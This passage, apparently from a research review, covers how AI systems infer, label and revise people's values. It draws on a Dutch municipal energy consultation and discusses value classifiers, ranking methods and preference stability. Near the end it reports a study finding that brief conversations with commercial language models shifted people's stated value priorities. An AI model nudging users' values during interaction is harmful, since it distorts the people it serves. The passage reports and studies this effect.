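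Models can merge values too, sometimes without anyone noticing. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) includes a prompt that makes a model replace any value with the closest match from a list of 301. The prompt doesn't allow the answer "none of these", so even an entirely new value gets the name of an existing one. In Axies, the person who added a value can object to a merge, but with this prompt nobody can tell what the model merged unless someone keeps the original wording.

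Some lists that models generate describe models' values instead of people's. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies five values for language models, including rule-following and rationality. Rationality had no correlation of 0.5 or more with any of Schwartz's values, which is a reason to be careful about using such a list for humans.

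### Letting people edit the list

Few studies let people change the list of values used to describe them. Yun and colleagues intended their toolkit to work with other lists, but their participants judged scores on a fixed one. *Value Faces* (2026) lets people inspect the values they have shown in messages to different people, but it also uses an existing framework.

Yao and colleagues went further by having participants pick the relevant values for each situation from an inventory, add any that were missing, and rank them all. To compare these rankings with the questionnaire, however, the researchers used a model to map every value onto Schwartz's ten. This is reasonable for comparing cultures, but it means that any value a participant added was analyzed under one of those ten instead of as a new value.

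In other projects, people name values from scratch. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) describes a seven-member advisory board on the Dutch government's use of language models. The members answered an open question about which values mattered most before they rated ten predefined ones. Six gave inclusion the highest score, and discussion showed they meant that a model should respond consistently whatever the user's gender, religion or origin. Asking the open question first is worth copying, because people who have seen a list may stop looking beyond it.

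Complaints are another source of values for the list. In the workshops behind *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026), participants brought diaries of exchanges in which an AI had behaved in ways that felt wrong, and worked out which of their values were at risk. Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues also held stakeholder workshops to identify and specify values for an app that helps people with chronic lung disease.

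None of these workshops started from values that a system had inferred about the participants. No published study seems to cover the full loop, in which people see their inferred values, change a shared list, and then see how the change affects everyone's results.

### When the values themselves change

A list of values that was right when people made it can go out of date. When the philosopher Ibo van de Poel wrote *Design for value change* (2018), value-sensitive design, the practice of building human values into technology from the start, had paid little attention to this problem. He proposed a classification of value change and recommended that designers aim for adaptability, flexibility and robustness in response.

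Different kinds of value change call for different revisions to the list. Sometimes a new value appears. *Value Change and Technological Design* (van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, 2023) points out that sustainability became a core value in energy technology only with the energy transition. Sometimes an existing value becomes relevant to a technology. TU Delft's *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?* gives the example of wind turbines, whose designers did not consider mental health until experience with the turbines raised the issue. In both cases someone has to add a value to the list. If people come to understand a value differently, its definition needs rewriting, and the value may need to be split. If they only start to rank it higher, the list can stay as it is.

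Adding a value can also correct an earlier omission, and whether it does affects how past data should be treated. Fairness was already in the residents' answers when researchers cut the energy list to five values, so restoring it means rereading those answers. If residents began to worry about turbine noise only after the turbines went up, the earlier profiles were accurate at the time and don't need to change.

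Values can also lose relevance. One of the COVID-19 lists contains "acceptance of misbehaviour", which hardly matters once the pandemic rules are lifted. Retiring such a value is safer than deleting it, because a deleted value could return unnoticed in a later pandemic. Retiring it means no longer asking people about it, but keeping its definition and old labels and checking new texts for it now and then.

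These changes are hard to forecast. In *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI* (2026), designers consistently struggled to anticipate how values would shift. Van de Poel and Kudina (2022), in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*, treat values as tools for evaluation that people carry over from earlier experience. If so, a list drawn from past opinions will be out of date whenever technology puts people in situations their experience doesn't cover. Liscio and colleagues suggest running Axies in repeated rounds, though their annotators did only one. A municipality could start a new round when a growing share of motivations fits no label, or when residents keep choosing "none of these".

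### Splitting "fairness" in two

Suppose Súdwest-Fryslân uses a list that contains fairness, cost-effectiveness and self-determination. Residents object that "fairness" covers two concerns: whether Friesland shares in the profits from the turbines it hosts, and whether a tenant without savings can take part in the energy transition. The municipality replaces fairness with regional benefits and equal opportunities. One Axies group used these same two values where the other group had fairness.

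If "fairness" is split into two values and 400 motivations carry the old label, someone has to reread all 400 and give each one new label, both or neither. Labels for the other values don't change. Motivations that never had the fairness label can stay as they are only if the new definitions cover no more than the old one did. If one of the new values, "regional benefits", includes local jobs and "fairness" did not, then motivations about jobs that nobody labelled as fairness belong under it, and someone has to search the whole collection for them. The existing classifier has no output for either new value.

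The weights change in a less obvious way. In the simplest method that Siebert and colleagues tested, a value's score is the sum of the points that a person gave to the options for which the value is relevant. Suppose a resident, Jelle, gave 40 points to the municipality taking the lead, 30 to residents doing it themselves and 30 to large-scale generation:

| Value | Relevant options | Jelle's score |
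|---|---|---|
| Fairness (before the split) | Municipality leads, large-scale generation | 70 |
| Cost-effectiveness | Residents do it, large-scale generation | 60 |
| Self-determination | Residents do it | 30 |
| Equal opportunities (after the split) | Municipality leads | 40 |
| Regional benefits (after the split) | Large-scale generation | 30 |

After fairness is split, cost-effectiveness replaces it as Jelle's top value, although he has not changed his mind about anything. A broad value collects more points because it is relevant to more options. Whoever controls the list can therefore move a concern down the ranking by splitting it, or up by merging it with another.

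Using his written reasons may not help. Suppose Jelle explained only his points for large-scale generation, and wrote that the profits should stay in Friesland. One of Siebert and colleagues' methods then treats cost-effectiveness as irrelevant to that option because he didn't mention it, and the score for cost-effectiveness falls to 30. Equal opportunities now comes first with 40, although he never mentioned that either. The old data can't show how much he cares about each half of fairness, so someone should ask him. His answers about cost-effectiveness and self-determination can still be used to compare those two values.

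Group results can change even more. Imagine that Sietske and Douwe both gave fairness 60 points and cost-effectiveness 40. Their identical scores hid a disagreement that appears once fairness is split into two values. Sietske now gives all 60 points to regional benefits, and Douwe gives all 60 to equal opportunities. On average, each new value gets 30 points and cost-effectiveness gets 40, so cost-effectiveness becomes the pair's top value even though neither of them ranks it first.

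Dividing people into groups with similar values avoids such averages, but the groups also depend on the list. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026) uses the value systems of 876 participants in the energy survey, all estimated on the five-value list, and suggests that clusters of residents could help the government propose different policies for different areas. Sietske and Douwe would share a cluster on the old list but probably not on the new one. After a value is split, the municipality has to redo the clusters and review any policy that relied on them.

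Other changes to the list require different amounts of work:

| Change | Labels | Individual weights | Group results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a value | Search all texts for it; keep the old labels | Compare it with every value already on the list | Recompute |
| Merge two values | Replace both labels with the new one | Estimate the merged value again; adding the old scores may count the same points twice | Recompute |
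| Split a value | Reread the texts that carried the old label, and others if the definitions grew | Estimate both new values; keep comparisons between the others | Recompute, including any clusters |
| Retire a value | Keep the old labels in the archive | Drop it and keep the order of the rest | Recompute |
| Redefine a value | Reread its texts and any that the new definition might cover | Estimate it again | Recompute |

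Splitting a value is not always worthwhile. The two policy experts in the later Axies comparison rated equal opportunities below 3 for energy decisions, and the researchers thought it was phrased too broadly. If the municipality does split the value, it should put the date and version of the list on every result it publishes. Otherwise, readers comparing this year's report with last year's may conclude that people in Súdwest-Fryslân care less about fairness, when only the list has changed.

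## Correcting the classifier that reads values in text

When a municipality splits fairness into two values, its classifier has to learn the new labels from examples. Classifiers also mislabel texts when the list of values stays the same, and a resident may find her sentence labelled with a value she never had in mind. Correcting that one label is easy, but it is harder to decide how the correction should change the way the classifier labels other people's sentences.

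### How a classifier learns, and what it gets wrong

Liscio and colleagues built their classifier by training RobBERT, a Dutch language model, to reproduce the labels that annotators had given to motivations from the energy survey. The task is *multi-label classification*, in which a text can receive several labels, one or none. Such a model typically produces a probability for each value and assigns the label if the probability exceeds a threshold.

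Researchers usually score these classifiers by *F1*, which penalises both false labels and missed ones:

F1 = 2 × correct labels / (2 × correct labels + false labels + missed labels)

Liscio and colleagues obtained an F1 of 0.64 with all their training data. If annotators had assigned 100 labels, a classifier with that score could find 64 of them, miss 36 and add 36 false ones. Two English models did hardly better on translated answers, at 0.65.

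Values are harder to classify when the list of possible values is longer. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) tested classifiers on sentences from news articles and party manifestos, using Schwartz's 19 values. It reports macro-F1, which averages the scores for each value so that rare values count as much as common ones. The best trained model scored 0.314. Three much larger language models, given instructions and definitions but no training on the task, scored no higher than 0.241. In a typical error, the trained model saw only a sentence about a minister who argued that maintaining living standards requires immigration, and it inferred caring. The annotators had chosen societal security.

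The threshold matters as much as the model when someone adds up the labels. In *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026), the classifier found 39% fewer value mentions than the expert annotators at the usual threshold of 0.5, and 28% more at a threshold tuned for the best macro-F1. Setting each value's threshold so that the classifier assigned it as often as the annotators did brought the total within 1% of theirs, with the same macro-F1. Changing the threshold alone can therefore make a town seem to care much more about its values.

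The evidence on language models is mixed. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) tested leading models on moral foundations, a different list of moral concerns, and found them comparable to the best human annotators. The models missed far fewer labels and added slightly more false ones. Yeste and Rosso tested models that were smaller or older than today's best, and they call their scores a lower bound. The studies also differ in what they count as a right answer. *Beyond Human Judgment* modelled the disagreement among annotators instead of assuming one true set of labels. A low F1 score can mean that the classifier is bad or that the text had no single right answer.

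### Whose reading counts as correct

Suppose a resident called Hylke writes, "Let the village run its own turbine." He is thinking that the profits could keep the village hall open for everyone, so he would label his sentence "cooperation". An annotator who sees only the sentence might label it "cost-effectiveness", while most annotators choose "self-determination". Training data usually keep only the majority's label.

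To estimate Hylke's values, the classifier should match Hylke's own reading of what he wrote, because the inference is about his reasons. For other purposes, such as predicting which values a social media user will see in her feed, it should match the reader's own reading. The majority's reading is a convenient substitute for either, but only to the extent that readers agree.

In *Taking a SEAT*, Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025) asked five people to label 50 motivations from the energy survey with 20 values. Their agreement on values, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.0144, barely better than chance. Their agreement on the topic of each motivation was 0.514, so they largely recognised what residents were writing about but found different values in it. The study was small, and agreement can be higher. The annotators of the news and manifesto corpus, who followed shared guidelines, reached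 0.486 on a comparable scale.

One response to disagreement among annotators is to treat it as error. *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification* (2022) found that classifiers improved when researchers removed the noisiest annotations before training. Removing them makes sense if the annotators were careless or confused. But a label that nobody else chose may come from someone who understood the text in a way the others couldn't, and a filter based only on disagreement will remove that label along with the mistakes.

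van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, show what the majority's reading can hide. They trained a model to recognise the moral concern of care in tweets. Trained on all the annotations, it scored 0.81 against the majority's labels but only 0.51 on average against those of individual annotators. The researchers then collected the labels differently, asking one annotator at a time and favouring people who had often chosen the rarer label. The score against the majority stayed at 0.81, while the average for individuals rose to 0.59 and the score for the worst-served tenth of annotators rose from 0.38 to 0.42. The method works best with a large and diverse pool of annotators, which a small municipality may not have.

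### Asking people whose choices and reasons conflict

Authors can settle what they meant, but a municipality can't ask all of them about every sentence. Liscio and colleagues therefore proposed a *disambiguation strategy* that selects whom to ask. It looks for people whose points and written reasons suggest different values, on the assumption that the largest conflicts reveal the worst mistakes. The procedure runs as follows:

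1. Train a first classifier on the labelled motivations of 10% of the participants, and use it to label everyone else's.
2. Rank each remaining person's values twice, once from the points she gave to the options and once from how often each value appears in her motivations.
3. Measure the distance between her two rankings.
4. Ask the 5% of participants with the largest distances whether the classifier read their motivations correctly, and collect the right labels.
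5. Retrain the classifier with those labels and return to labelling the rest.

The Kemeny distance compares two rankings one pair of values at a time. A pair adds 2 if the rankings put it in opposite orders, 1 if only one ranking ties the two values, and 0 if the rankings agree. Suppose Femke's points give cost-effectiveness ≻ leadership ≻ self-determination, while her motivations put self-determination first and tie the other two. Self-determination is below both other values in one ranking and above both in the other, which adds 4. The tie adds 1, so the distance is 5 out of a possible 6.

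The classifier came close to its full score of 0.64 after training on about 30% of the motivations, or roughly 900 texts. It did so just as fast when the researchers picked participants at random or picked the motivations it classified with the least certainty. Estimates of people's value rankings also improved at similar rates under all three methods. At about 15% of the data, choosing by uncertainty gave slightly worse rankings than the other two methods, but the difference was too small to support a conclusion.

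Liscio and colleagues offer two explanations. The accuracy of the rankings depends mainly on how many motivations the classifier labels correctly, and all three methods improved the classifier equally on such a small dataset. The distance between a person's two rankings may also be a poor guide to whose answers are most informative. Even with the annotators' own labels, this distance averaged 8.0 out of a possible 20, so a large distance is normal and doesn't imply a misreading.

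The way ties are counted supports the second explanation. Someone who wrote a single motivation expressing a single value has four values tied for last place. If her points rank all five values without ties, those four tied values alone add 6 to the distance between her two rankings, even if both put the same value first. The strategy did tend to pick people who had written little. Counting only reversed pairs would remove this problem, though nobody seems to have tested whether it would find more mistakes.

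A more basic limitation is that the researchers didn't ask the participants anything. The survey was over, so whenever the strategy selected someone, the researchers looked up the labels that annotators had given her motivations. The experiment therefore compares ways of choosing which texts to have labelled. It can't show whether residents would answer, agree with the annotators, or reconsider their choices after the exchange. If residents often disagree with annotators, as Hylke does, a classifier that learned from residents might score lower on this test while describing them better.

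Random selection looks like the better default for a municipality. It is simpler, and it shows how often the classifier misreads residents in general, which a sample of the most conflicted people cannot. Selecting the most conflicted people would also miss anyone whose motivations the classifier misread in a way that happened to fit their points. Liscio and colleagues warn that this strategy could train the classifier on unrepresentative or noisy data because it selects extreme cases.

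How the system asks will affect the answers. In *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 proposed values, rights and duties that might bear on everyday situations, and three annotators judged each proposal. All three approved 91% of the proposals, and when annotators were asked what was missing, they suggested something only 0.35% of the time. The contrast between this high approval and the kappa of 0.0144 fits Wu's finding that people easily accept answers they didn't choose, although judging situations is different from labelling residents' answers. A participant should therefore pick her own labels here too before she sees the classifier's.

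She should also be able to say that she mentioned a value to reject it. "I don't want the municipality deciding this for me" is about leadership but doesn't support it. The survey's annotators recorded values only where they supported a choice, so a classifier trained on those labels can't mark opposition. The model that Sorensen and colleagues trained can, because it predicts whether a value supports an action, opposes it or could do either.

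### Classifiers fitted to individual readers

If people read values differently, a classifier could learn each person's way of reading. In *Whose Values*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) built such a classifier for social media. They collected 5,211 posts from the X feeds of 281 Americans and had 1,079 other participants each rate how strongly 30 of the posts expressed Schwartz's 19 values. All the raters first completed training and had to pass a short test.

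Even so, two people's ratings of the same post had an average rank correlation of only 0.201, where 1 means they ranked the values in the same order. Part of the reason seems to be that raters project their own values onto posts. For eight of the 19 values, how strongly a rater held the value predicted how likely she was to see it in a post.

To learn how a new person reads values in posts, the researchers asked her 25 questions, each about how much one post reflected one value. They chose the pairs of post and value that best captured how raters differed in a pilot, where 51 people rated the same 30 posts. A separate model for each value then combined her answers with predictions from a version of GPT-4o trained on posts that people had agreed about.

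| Compared with one person's ratings | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on high-agreement posts | 0.294 |
| The same model, personalised | 0.334 |

The personalised model predicted a person's ratings better than other people's ratings did. Most of the improvement over plain GPT-4o came from learning the shared reading, and personalisation added only 0.04 to the correlation. All the correlations are low, partly because the measure gives low scores to posts that express few values. Men and Republicans gained more from personalisation than others, which suggests that the shared reading fitted them less well. The study covered only Americans and posts on X, and its 25 questions left out several values, including humility, whose predictions personalisation changed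 most.

The small study of the energy survey had a similar result. Dobrinoiu and colleagues gave a language model a reader's labels for the sentiment, emotion, argument and topic of a motivation and nine similar ones, but none of her value labels. The model's F1 in predicting which values she would find rose from 0.217 to about 0.35 on average.

These classifiers predict which values a *reader* will see in someone else's text. That suits a social media feed, but the people running a consultation need to know what Hylke meant, and his views on strangers' posts may be a poor guide to that. The nearest equivalent would be to have residents label a few of their own motivations and use those labels to interpret the rest. But most people in the energy survey wrote only a handful, so they might as well label them all.

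### How far one correction should reach

A correction should always change the person's own label. Whether it should also change the classifier depends on why the classifier was wrong.

Hylke's sentence doesn't mention the village hall. If the municipality retrains the classifier on his label, the classifier will associate village turbines with cooperation and may misread neighbours who simply want control over their own power. His correction should therefore apply only to him. But suppose the classifier had missed the cooperation in "we should do this together with the whole street". Any reader could have seen it there, so that correction should be used to retrain the classifier for everyone.

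One way to tell these cases apart is to show the sentence, without the author's label, to a few other people. If they find the value too, the evidence is in the text and the classifier can learn from it. If they don't, the author was probably drawing on something only she knew.

Sometimes only certain readers will find a value in a text, and then a person's correction may belong in a model for people like her. How people have labelled earlier texts is a better basis for choosing that group than age or gender. Municipalities often have age and gender on file, but Dobrinoiu and colleagues cite research in which demographic information did not significantly improve predictions of how people label texts. Asking a language model to imagine what a group would say is risky, since Yao and colleagues found that simulated members of a culture disproportionately resembled particular subgroups. Even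 in a well-chosen group, some members will not share the corrected reading, so they need to see that their labels have changed.

Correcting a classifier can also change how it labels texts that nobody complained about. This is a particular risk when the classifier is a language model that follows written instructions, because a new example or clearer definition applies to every text it reads afterwards. In their study of context and moral knowledge, Yeste and Rosso added two short passages of definitions and guidance to what a trained classifier read. This changed the labels of 46.5% of sentences. Of those, 23% became entirely correct and 20% stopped being correct. With the full document and a passage on societal security, the classifier correctly labelled the minister's sentence on immigration. But the same passage led it to wrongly add the societal security label to another sentence in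 the document, in which a commissioner admitted that irregular arrivals must be handled better.

The scores still improved overall, so correcting classifiers can still be worthwhile, but this is a reason to test each correction first on motivations whose writers have already confirmed the labels. If a correction fixes the label on one sentence but makes the labels on five others wrong, the municipality can keep it as a private correction.

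### Minority languages and dialects

Corrections from people who write in a minority language should often be applied beyond their own profiles, because others who write in it probably have the same error in theirs. Súdwest-Fryslân is in a province where many people speak Frisian, and a classifier trained on Dutch might not connect *mienskip*, the Frisian word for community, with cooperation. It might also misread dialect words in Dutch answers. Liscio and colleagues used only Dutch answers and their English translations, and say that underrepresented languages still need testing.

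An overall F1 score can hide poor performance in one language. If 3% of the answers are in Frisian, a classifier could misread all of them and its overall F1 would drop very little. The municipality should therefore score the classifier separately for each language.

In the study of measurement, Yeste and Rosso measured these errors in the corpus of news and manifestos, which covers nine languages, with all non-English documents machine-translated into English. Thresholds that got the overall total right still got the totals for single languages wrong by 16.5% on average and by up to 45%. Differences between languages also shrank by about 40%. To see why, suppose a classifier finds half of the real mentions of a value and wrongly flags 5% of the other sentences. If the value appears in 14% of one group's sentences and 6% of another's, the classifier reports 11.3% and 7.7%, so a minority whose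 values really are different will look more like everyone else.

Human labels from each group can correct the totals without retraining the classifier. Suppose the classifier estimates that 10% of all Frisian answers express cooperation. In a sample labelled by Frisian speakers, it estimates 8%, but the speakers found 14%, so the municipality adds the 6-point difference and reports 16%. Estimates of this kind, based on the classifier's calibrated probabilities, detected 86% of the clear differences between languages, compared with 49% for simple counts. They don't change individual labels, so a resident whose answer the classifier misread still has to correct the label herself.

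These corrections depend on accurate labels. Each language in the corpus had its own team of annotators, and the teams found values in anywhere from 30% to 86% of sentences, so some of the differences between languages may be differences between teams. The method also needs about 20 labelled documents per group, which in this corpus meant some 600 sentences. With only about six documents per language, it did worse than simple counts. A municipality that receives forty short answers in Frisian has too little text for such a sample, but it can have a Frisian speaker read all forty and ask the people who wrote them about any unclear answers.

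## Revising how much weight a person gives each value

Even if the classifier labels every motivation correctly, the municipality still doesn't know which values matter most to each resident, because a label shows only that the resident mentioned a value. Someone has to infer a ranking from the resident's labels and the points they assigned, and the resident may reject that ranking even if they accept every label.

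### From points and reasons to a ranking

Siebert and colleagues proposed five methods for this in 2022, and Liscio and colleagues later developed them further. Four of them start from the table that links values to policy options, called the *value-option matrix*, or VO, which is initially the same for every participant. A cell contains 1 if participants, counted together, mentioned that value in at least 20 motivations supporting that option, and 0 otherwise.

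The simplest method uses only a person's choices. It multiplies the matrix by C, the list of points she gave to the options:

U = VO × C

As with Jelle's scores, this adds up her points for the options to which each value is relevant. In an example from Liscio and colleagues, a participant, here called Anke, divides her 100 points as (10, 20, 30, 20, 0, 20):

| Value | Municipality leads (10) | Residents do it (20) | Market decides (30) | Large-scale generation (20) | Storage (0) | Energy supplier (20) | Score |
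|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Nature and landscape | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 70 |
| Leadership | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Cooperation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 80 |
| Self-determination | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 30 |

Her ranking, from highest to lowest, is cost-effectiveness, cooperation, nature, leadership and self-determination. The scores add up to 340 because the same points count toward several values, so only the order of the scores should be used.

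Cost-effectiveness is relevant to all six options, so it scores 100 however a person divides her points. This method therefore ranks it first, or joint first, for everyone, and all 500 participants who wrote no motivation would appear to care most about cost-effectiveness.

Another method ignores a person's points and ranks the values by how often she mentions them in her motivations.

The other three methods combine choices and motivations. One uses motivations to break ties. If two values have the same score and Anke mentioned only one of them, that one ranks higher. Another assumes that a reason given for one option doesn't apply to another. If Anke supports the municipality's lead because she values leadership, and the residents' option because she values self-determination, this method removes each value from the other option. Her score for leadership falls to 40 and her score for self-determination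 to 20.

The last method lets motivations override choices. When a person explains an option with a value that ranks below others she didn't mention, the method assumes that the matrix was wrong about her. It sets the cells of those higher-ranked values to 0 for that option. Suppose Anke writes that she chose the market option because companies would take charge, which is about leadership alone. Cost-effectiveness and cooperation each lose the 30 points she gave that option:

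| Value | Points alone | She names leadership for the market option | She names cooperation for large-scale generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 70 | 80 |
| Nature and landscape | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Leadership | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Cooperation | 80 | 50 | 80 |
| Self-determination | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Leadership still ranks only third, behind two values she never mentioned. The method can't add points to the value she named, although it can subtract them from other values.

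The last column shows what would happen to Anke's original scores if she had chosen large-scale generation for the sake of cooperation. Cost-effectiveness would lose 20 points, but cooperation would gain none, because the matrix has no link between cooperation and that option and the method only deletes links. The tie-breaker would then put cooperation first, which seems right. But if Anke had moved 10 points from the supplier option to storage, cooperation would have only 70 points and cost-effectiveness would stay first with 80. Adding the missing link would raise cooperation to 90.

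The link is missing because only 17 motivations mentioned cooperation for large-scale generation, three short of the threshold. With three more mentions, Anke's score for cooperation would have been 100, level with cost-effectiveness. However, the matrix that Siebert and colleagues published in 2022 has a 1 in the cell for this link. Anke's inferred values thus depend on what other people wrote, and she could not tell this from her ranking. A system that invites her to revise the ranking should show her the links behind it and let her add or remove them.

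The printed algorithm for the overriding method does not match its description. According to the description, the method keeps the link to a value if the person mentions that value in any of her motivations. The algorithm does not check for this, so if Anke wrote that she chose an option for both leadership and cost, it would delete the link to cost.

The deletions become a bigger problem when the methods are used repeatedly. The matrix starts with 21 links, and combining the three mixed methods leaves each person with 15.7 on average. Liscio and colleagues warn that several rounds of deliberation could empty the matrix, or let the latest round accidentally override the earlier ones.

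### Testing the rankings without asking the participants

To evaluate the methods, two people who knew the energy consultation read participants' points and motivations. Without seeing the methods' rankings, they judged which value in each pair ranked higher for that participant, or whether the two were equal. They made 1,047 comparisons and answered "I do not know" in 281 of them. They agreed on 45% of the 269 comparisons that both judged, with a kappa of 0.247.

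The combined method matched the judgements they agreed on 2.64 times as often as choices alone did (3.31 times in the 2022 version of the study). This ratio is less impressive than it sounds, because choices alone matched at most 38% of the judgements (the combined method can't exceed 100%), and guessing among three answers would match about a third. The researchers had also picked only pairs of values that the methods ranked differently. Motivations alone did almost as well as the combined method, so the experiment supports reading what people write much more than it supports the matrix.

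The municipality would draw very different conclusions depending on the method. On average, leadership ranks last, statistically tied with self-determination, when the method uses only people's choices, and first when it uses only their motivations.

But the experiment can't show which ranking is right about the participants, because nobody asked them. The evaluators had the same points and motivations as the methods. If Anke left out her main reason, the evaluators and the methods would both miss it and could still agree. The evaluators disagreed on more than half of the comparisons they shared, which suggests that it's often unclear from a participant's answers how she ranks two values. The main analysis left out those comparisons, where asking her would help most.

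Liscio and colleagues say that consulting the participants would be most effective. A municipality could do this cheaply by asking a random sample of residents the same questions about themselves before showing them any estimate. It could then compare the methods' estimates and the evaluators' judgments with the residents' answers.

The evaluators' test also relied on labels from human annotators. When Liscio and colleagues used the classifier's labels instead, the rankings changed by an average Kemeny distance of 1.88, slightly less than the effect of reversing one pair of values. The effect varied widely between people, so the classifier's mistakes would give some residents a very different ranking.

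Siebert and colleagues imagine an agent that checks its estimate by asking, "Privacy is more important than social recognition to you. Is that correct?" This is a poor way to find mistakes, because people in Wu's experiment readily defended choices they hadn't made. "Which of these matters more to you here?" is just as short and doesn't suggest an answer.

Other researchers are trying to learn weights from behaviour without written reasons. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*, tested their algorithms on simulated firefighters and on simulated drivers choosing routes through a network inspired by Shanghai's roads. The drivers' weights were harder to learn when values tended to go together. Researchers can check estimates from a simulation against the weights they set, but to check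 a resident's weights they have to ask her.

### Setting the weights directly

A system can let people set the weights themselves instead of estimating them. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025) gave users of X a slider from −1 to 1 for each of Schwartz's 19 values. GPT-4o rates how strongly a post expresses each value, from 0 to 6, and the system multiplies each rating by the user's weight for that value and adds up the results. Negative weights let people oppose a value, which Anke's matrix can't express. For example, a post that strongly expresses caring and nothing else scores 6 for someone whose caring slider is at 1, and −6 for someone whose slider is at −1.

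In one experiment, 250 Americans set their sliders and then tried to pick which of two unlabelled versions of their feed was ordered by their own weights and not by X. Participants who had changed one slider were right 72.6% of the time, and those who had changed more than one were right 61.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. So people who revise several weights at once often can't tell from the result whether the revision did what they wanted.

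Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also compared slider settings with answers to a values questionnaire for the 47 participants who could move all 19 sliders, and found an average correlation of 0.39. People may have set the sliders carelessly, or they may want different things from a feed than from life. For example, someone who values achievement may be tired of reading about other people's promotions. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because each person used the sliders in only one session.

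*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) offers some support for the more charitable explanation. Its young adult participants clearly distinguished the content that draws engagement from the content that an ideal feed should prioritise. Their answers also reflected concerns about what other people should see. They judged the balance of the whole feed instead of rating posts one by one, and traded values such as trustworthiness and relevance against each other. The study recommends making these trade-offs visible and helping people reflect, as well as giving them controls.

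Sliders let a person set every value to the maximum without giving anything up. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues admit that their interface hid some conflicts between values in this way. Dividing a fixed number of points among the values forces people to choose, but it takes more effort. Showing which posts drop out of the feed when a person raises a slider might do the same with less effort.

*Alexandria* (2025) lets people revise both the list of values and their weights. Users start with a varied selection from a large library of values and choose to promote, demote or ignore each one. They can then search for other values and adjust the weight of each with a slider, which immediately reorders their feed. They can change any of these choices later. A resident in the energy consultation whose main concern was missing from the five-value list would have needed a similar way to add it.

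In a feed, the user's setting is final, but a consultation has to describe what residents care about, and residents can misjudge their own values. As with labels, Anke should therefore rank her values herself before she sees the estimate. She can then look at the links and motivations behind the estimate and change either her ranking or the estimated one. If she puts cooperation first and the estimate doesn't, the cause may well be a missing link that affects other residents too.

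### Telling a revision from noise

A person who weights her values differently in June than in April may have changed her mind, but people also give different answers when nothing relevant has changed. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured how often this happens by asking people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions appeared in every session, with the patients and their characteristics in a different order.

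In the larger of two studies, which analyzed 52 people, participants gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time when almost everyone agreed about the case. On controversial cases they did so 86% to 88% of the time, and only five people never changed an answer. People took longer over their unusual answers than their usual ones, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. Answers were least stable when a person's other answers suggested that they gave the two patients nearly equal priority.

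If someone gives her usual answer 86% of the time, and her answers are independent, her answers to the same question asked twice will differ 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). A municipality that repeated a close question a year later could therefore conclude that she had changed her mind when she hadn't.

Estimating weights from the answers adds more noise. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions. Two models of the same person agreed 79.6% of the time on average, only slightly more than the 73.4% for models of different people. When the researchers simulated a respondent who always followed the same rule, models from different sessions agreed only 88.6% of the time, so more than half of the disagreement between a real person's models could come from fitting each one to so few answers. The energy consultation provides far less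 data, since each participant divided points among just six options.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the kidney study with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, participants changed their answers to the same question 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. Many of the more stable participants relied on fewer of the patients' characteristics as the sessions went on. An AI can't tell from their choices alone whether they were getting tired, in which case it should ignore the change, or had worked out what mattered to them, in which case it should follow their later answers.

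Other participants kept changing how much importance they gave each characteristic. Models trained on each person's own answers had error rates up to 16 percentage points higher for the participants who were least stable on both of the study's measures than for the most stable group. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show why someone's preferences changed, and recommend collecting people's reasons as well. This is a strong argument for keeping written motivations in a consultation, even though they are harder to process than points.

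Both studies used hypothetical patients and ordinary people with no stake in the decision. Two weeks is also too short to show much about how values change over years. An unstable choice doesn't prove that the person's weights are unstable. Someone who cares almost equally about cost and landscape may pick either one on a given day without her weights changing. An accurate record would show a tie, and a system that reported a change of mind every time she switched would be wrong.

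A changed weight is a revision if the person stands by it after considering what she would give up, and it is noise if it only reflects the order of the questions, her tiredness or a near tie. Her reason for the change helps to tell the two apart. If Anke puts self-determination first because her supplier went bankrupt, that is good evidence of a revision even if she has said it only once. If she gives no reason, the system can ask again a few days later. A person who gives her unusual answer 14% of the time would give it twice in a row only 2% of the time, again assuming the answers are independent. Asking again works less well if both answers share a cause, such as a bad week at work.

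Waiting for confirmation makes sense before reporting that residents' values have changed, but not before obeying an instruction. If Anke tells an assistant that acts for her to stop putting cost first, it should stop at once, because she can always change the setting back.

The system itself can also temporarily change the priorities a person reports. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), brief interactions with each of three commercial language models moved people's reported priorities toward openness to change and self-enhancement, and away from conservation and self-transcendence. The shift had faded by the next task. An agent that helps someone reconsider her weights could therefore influence those weights during the conversation, so it should ask her to confirm important changes after a break.

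A more consistent estimate of a person's values isn't necessarily more accurate. In the study by Yun and colleagues, for eight of the 19 values, the model's answers to questions about the same value were more consistent with one another than the participants' own answers were, yet most participants preferred their own chart.

### Weights that depend on the situation

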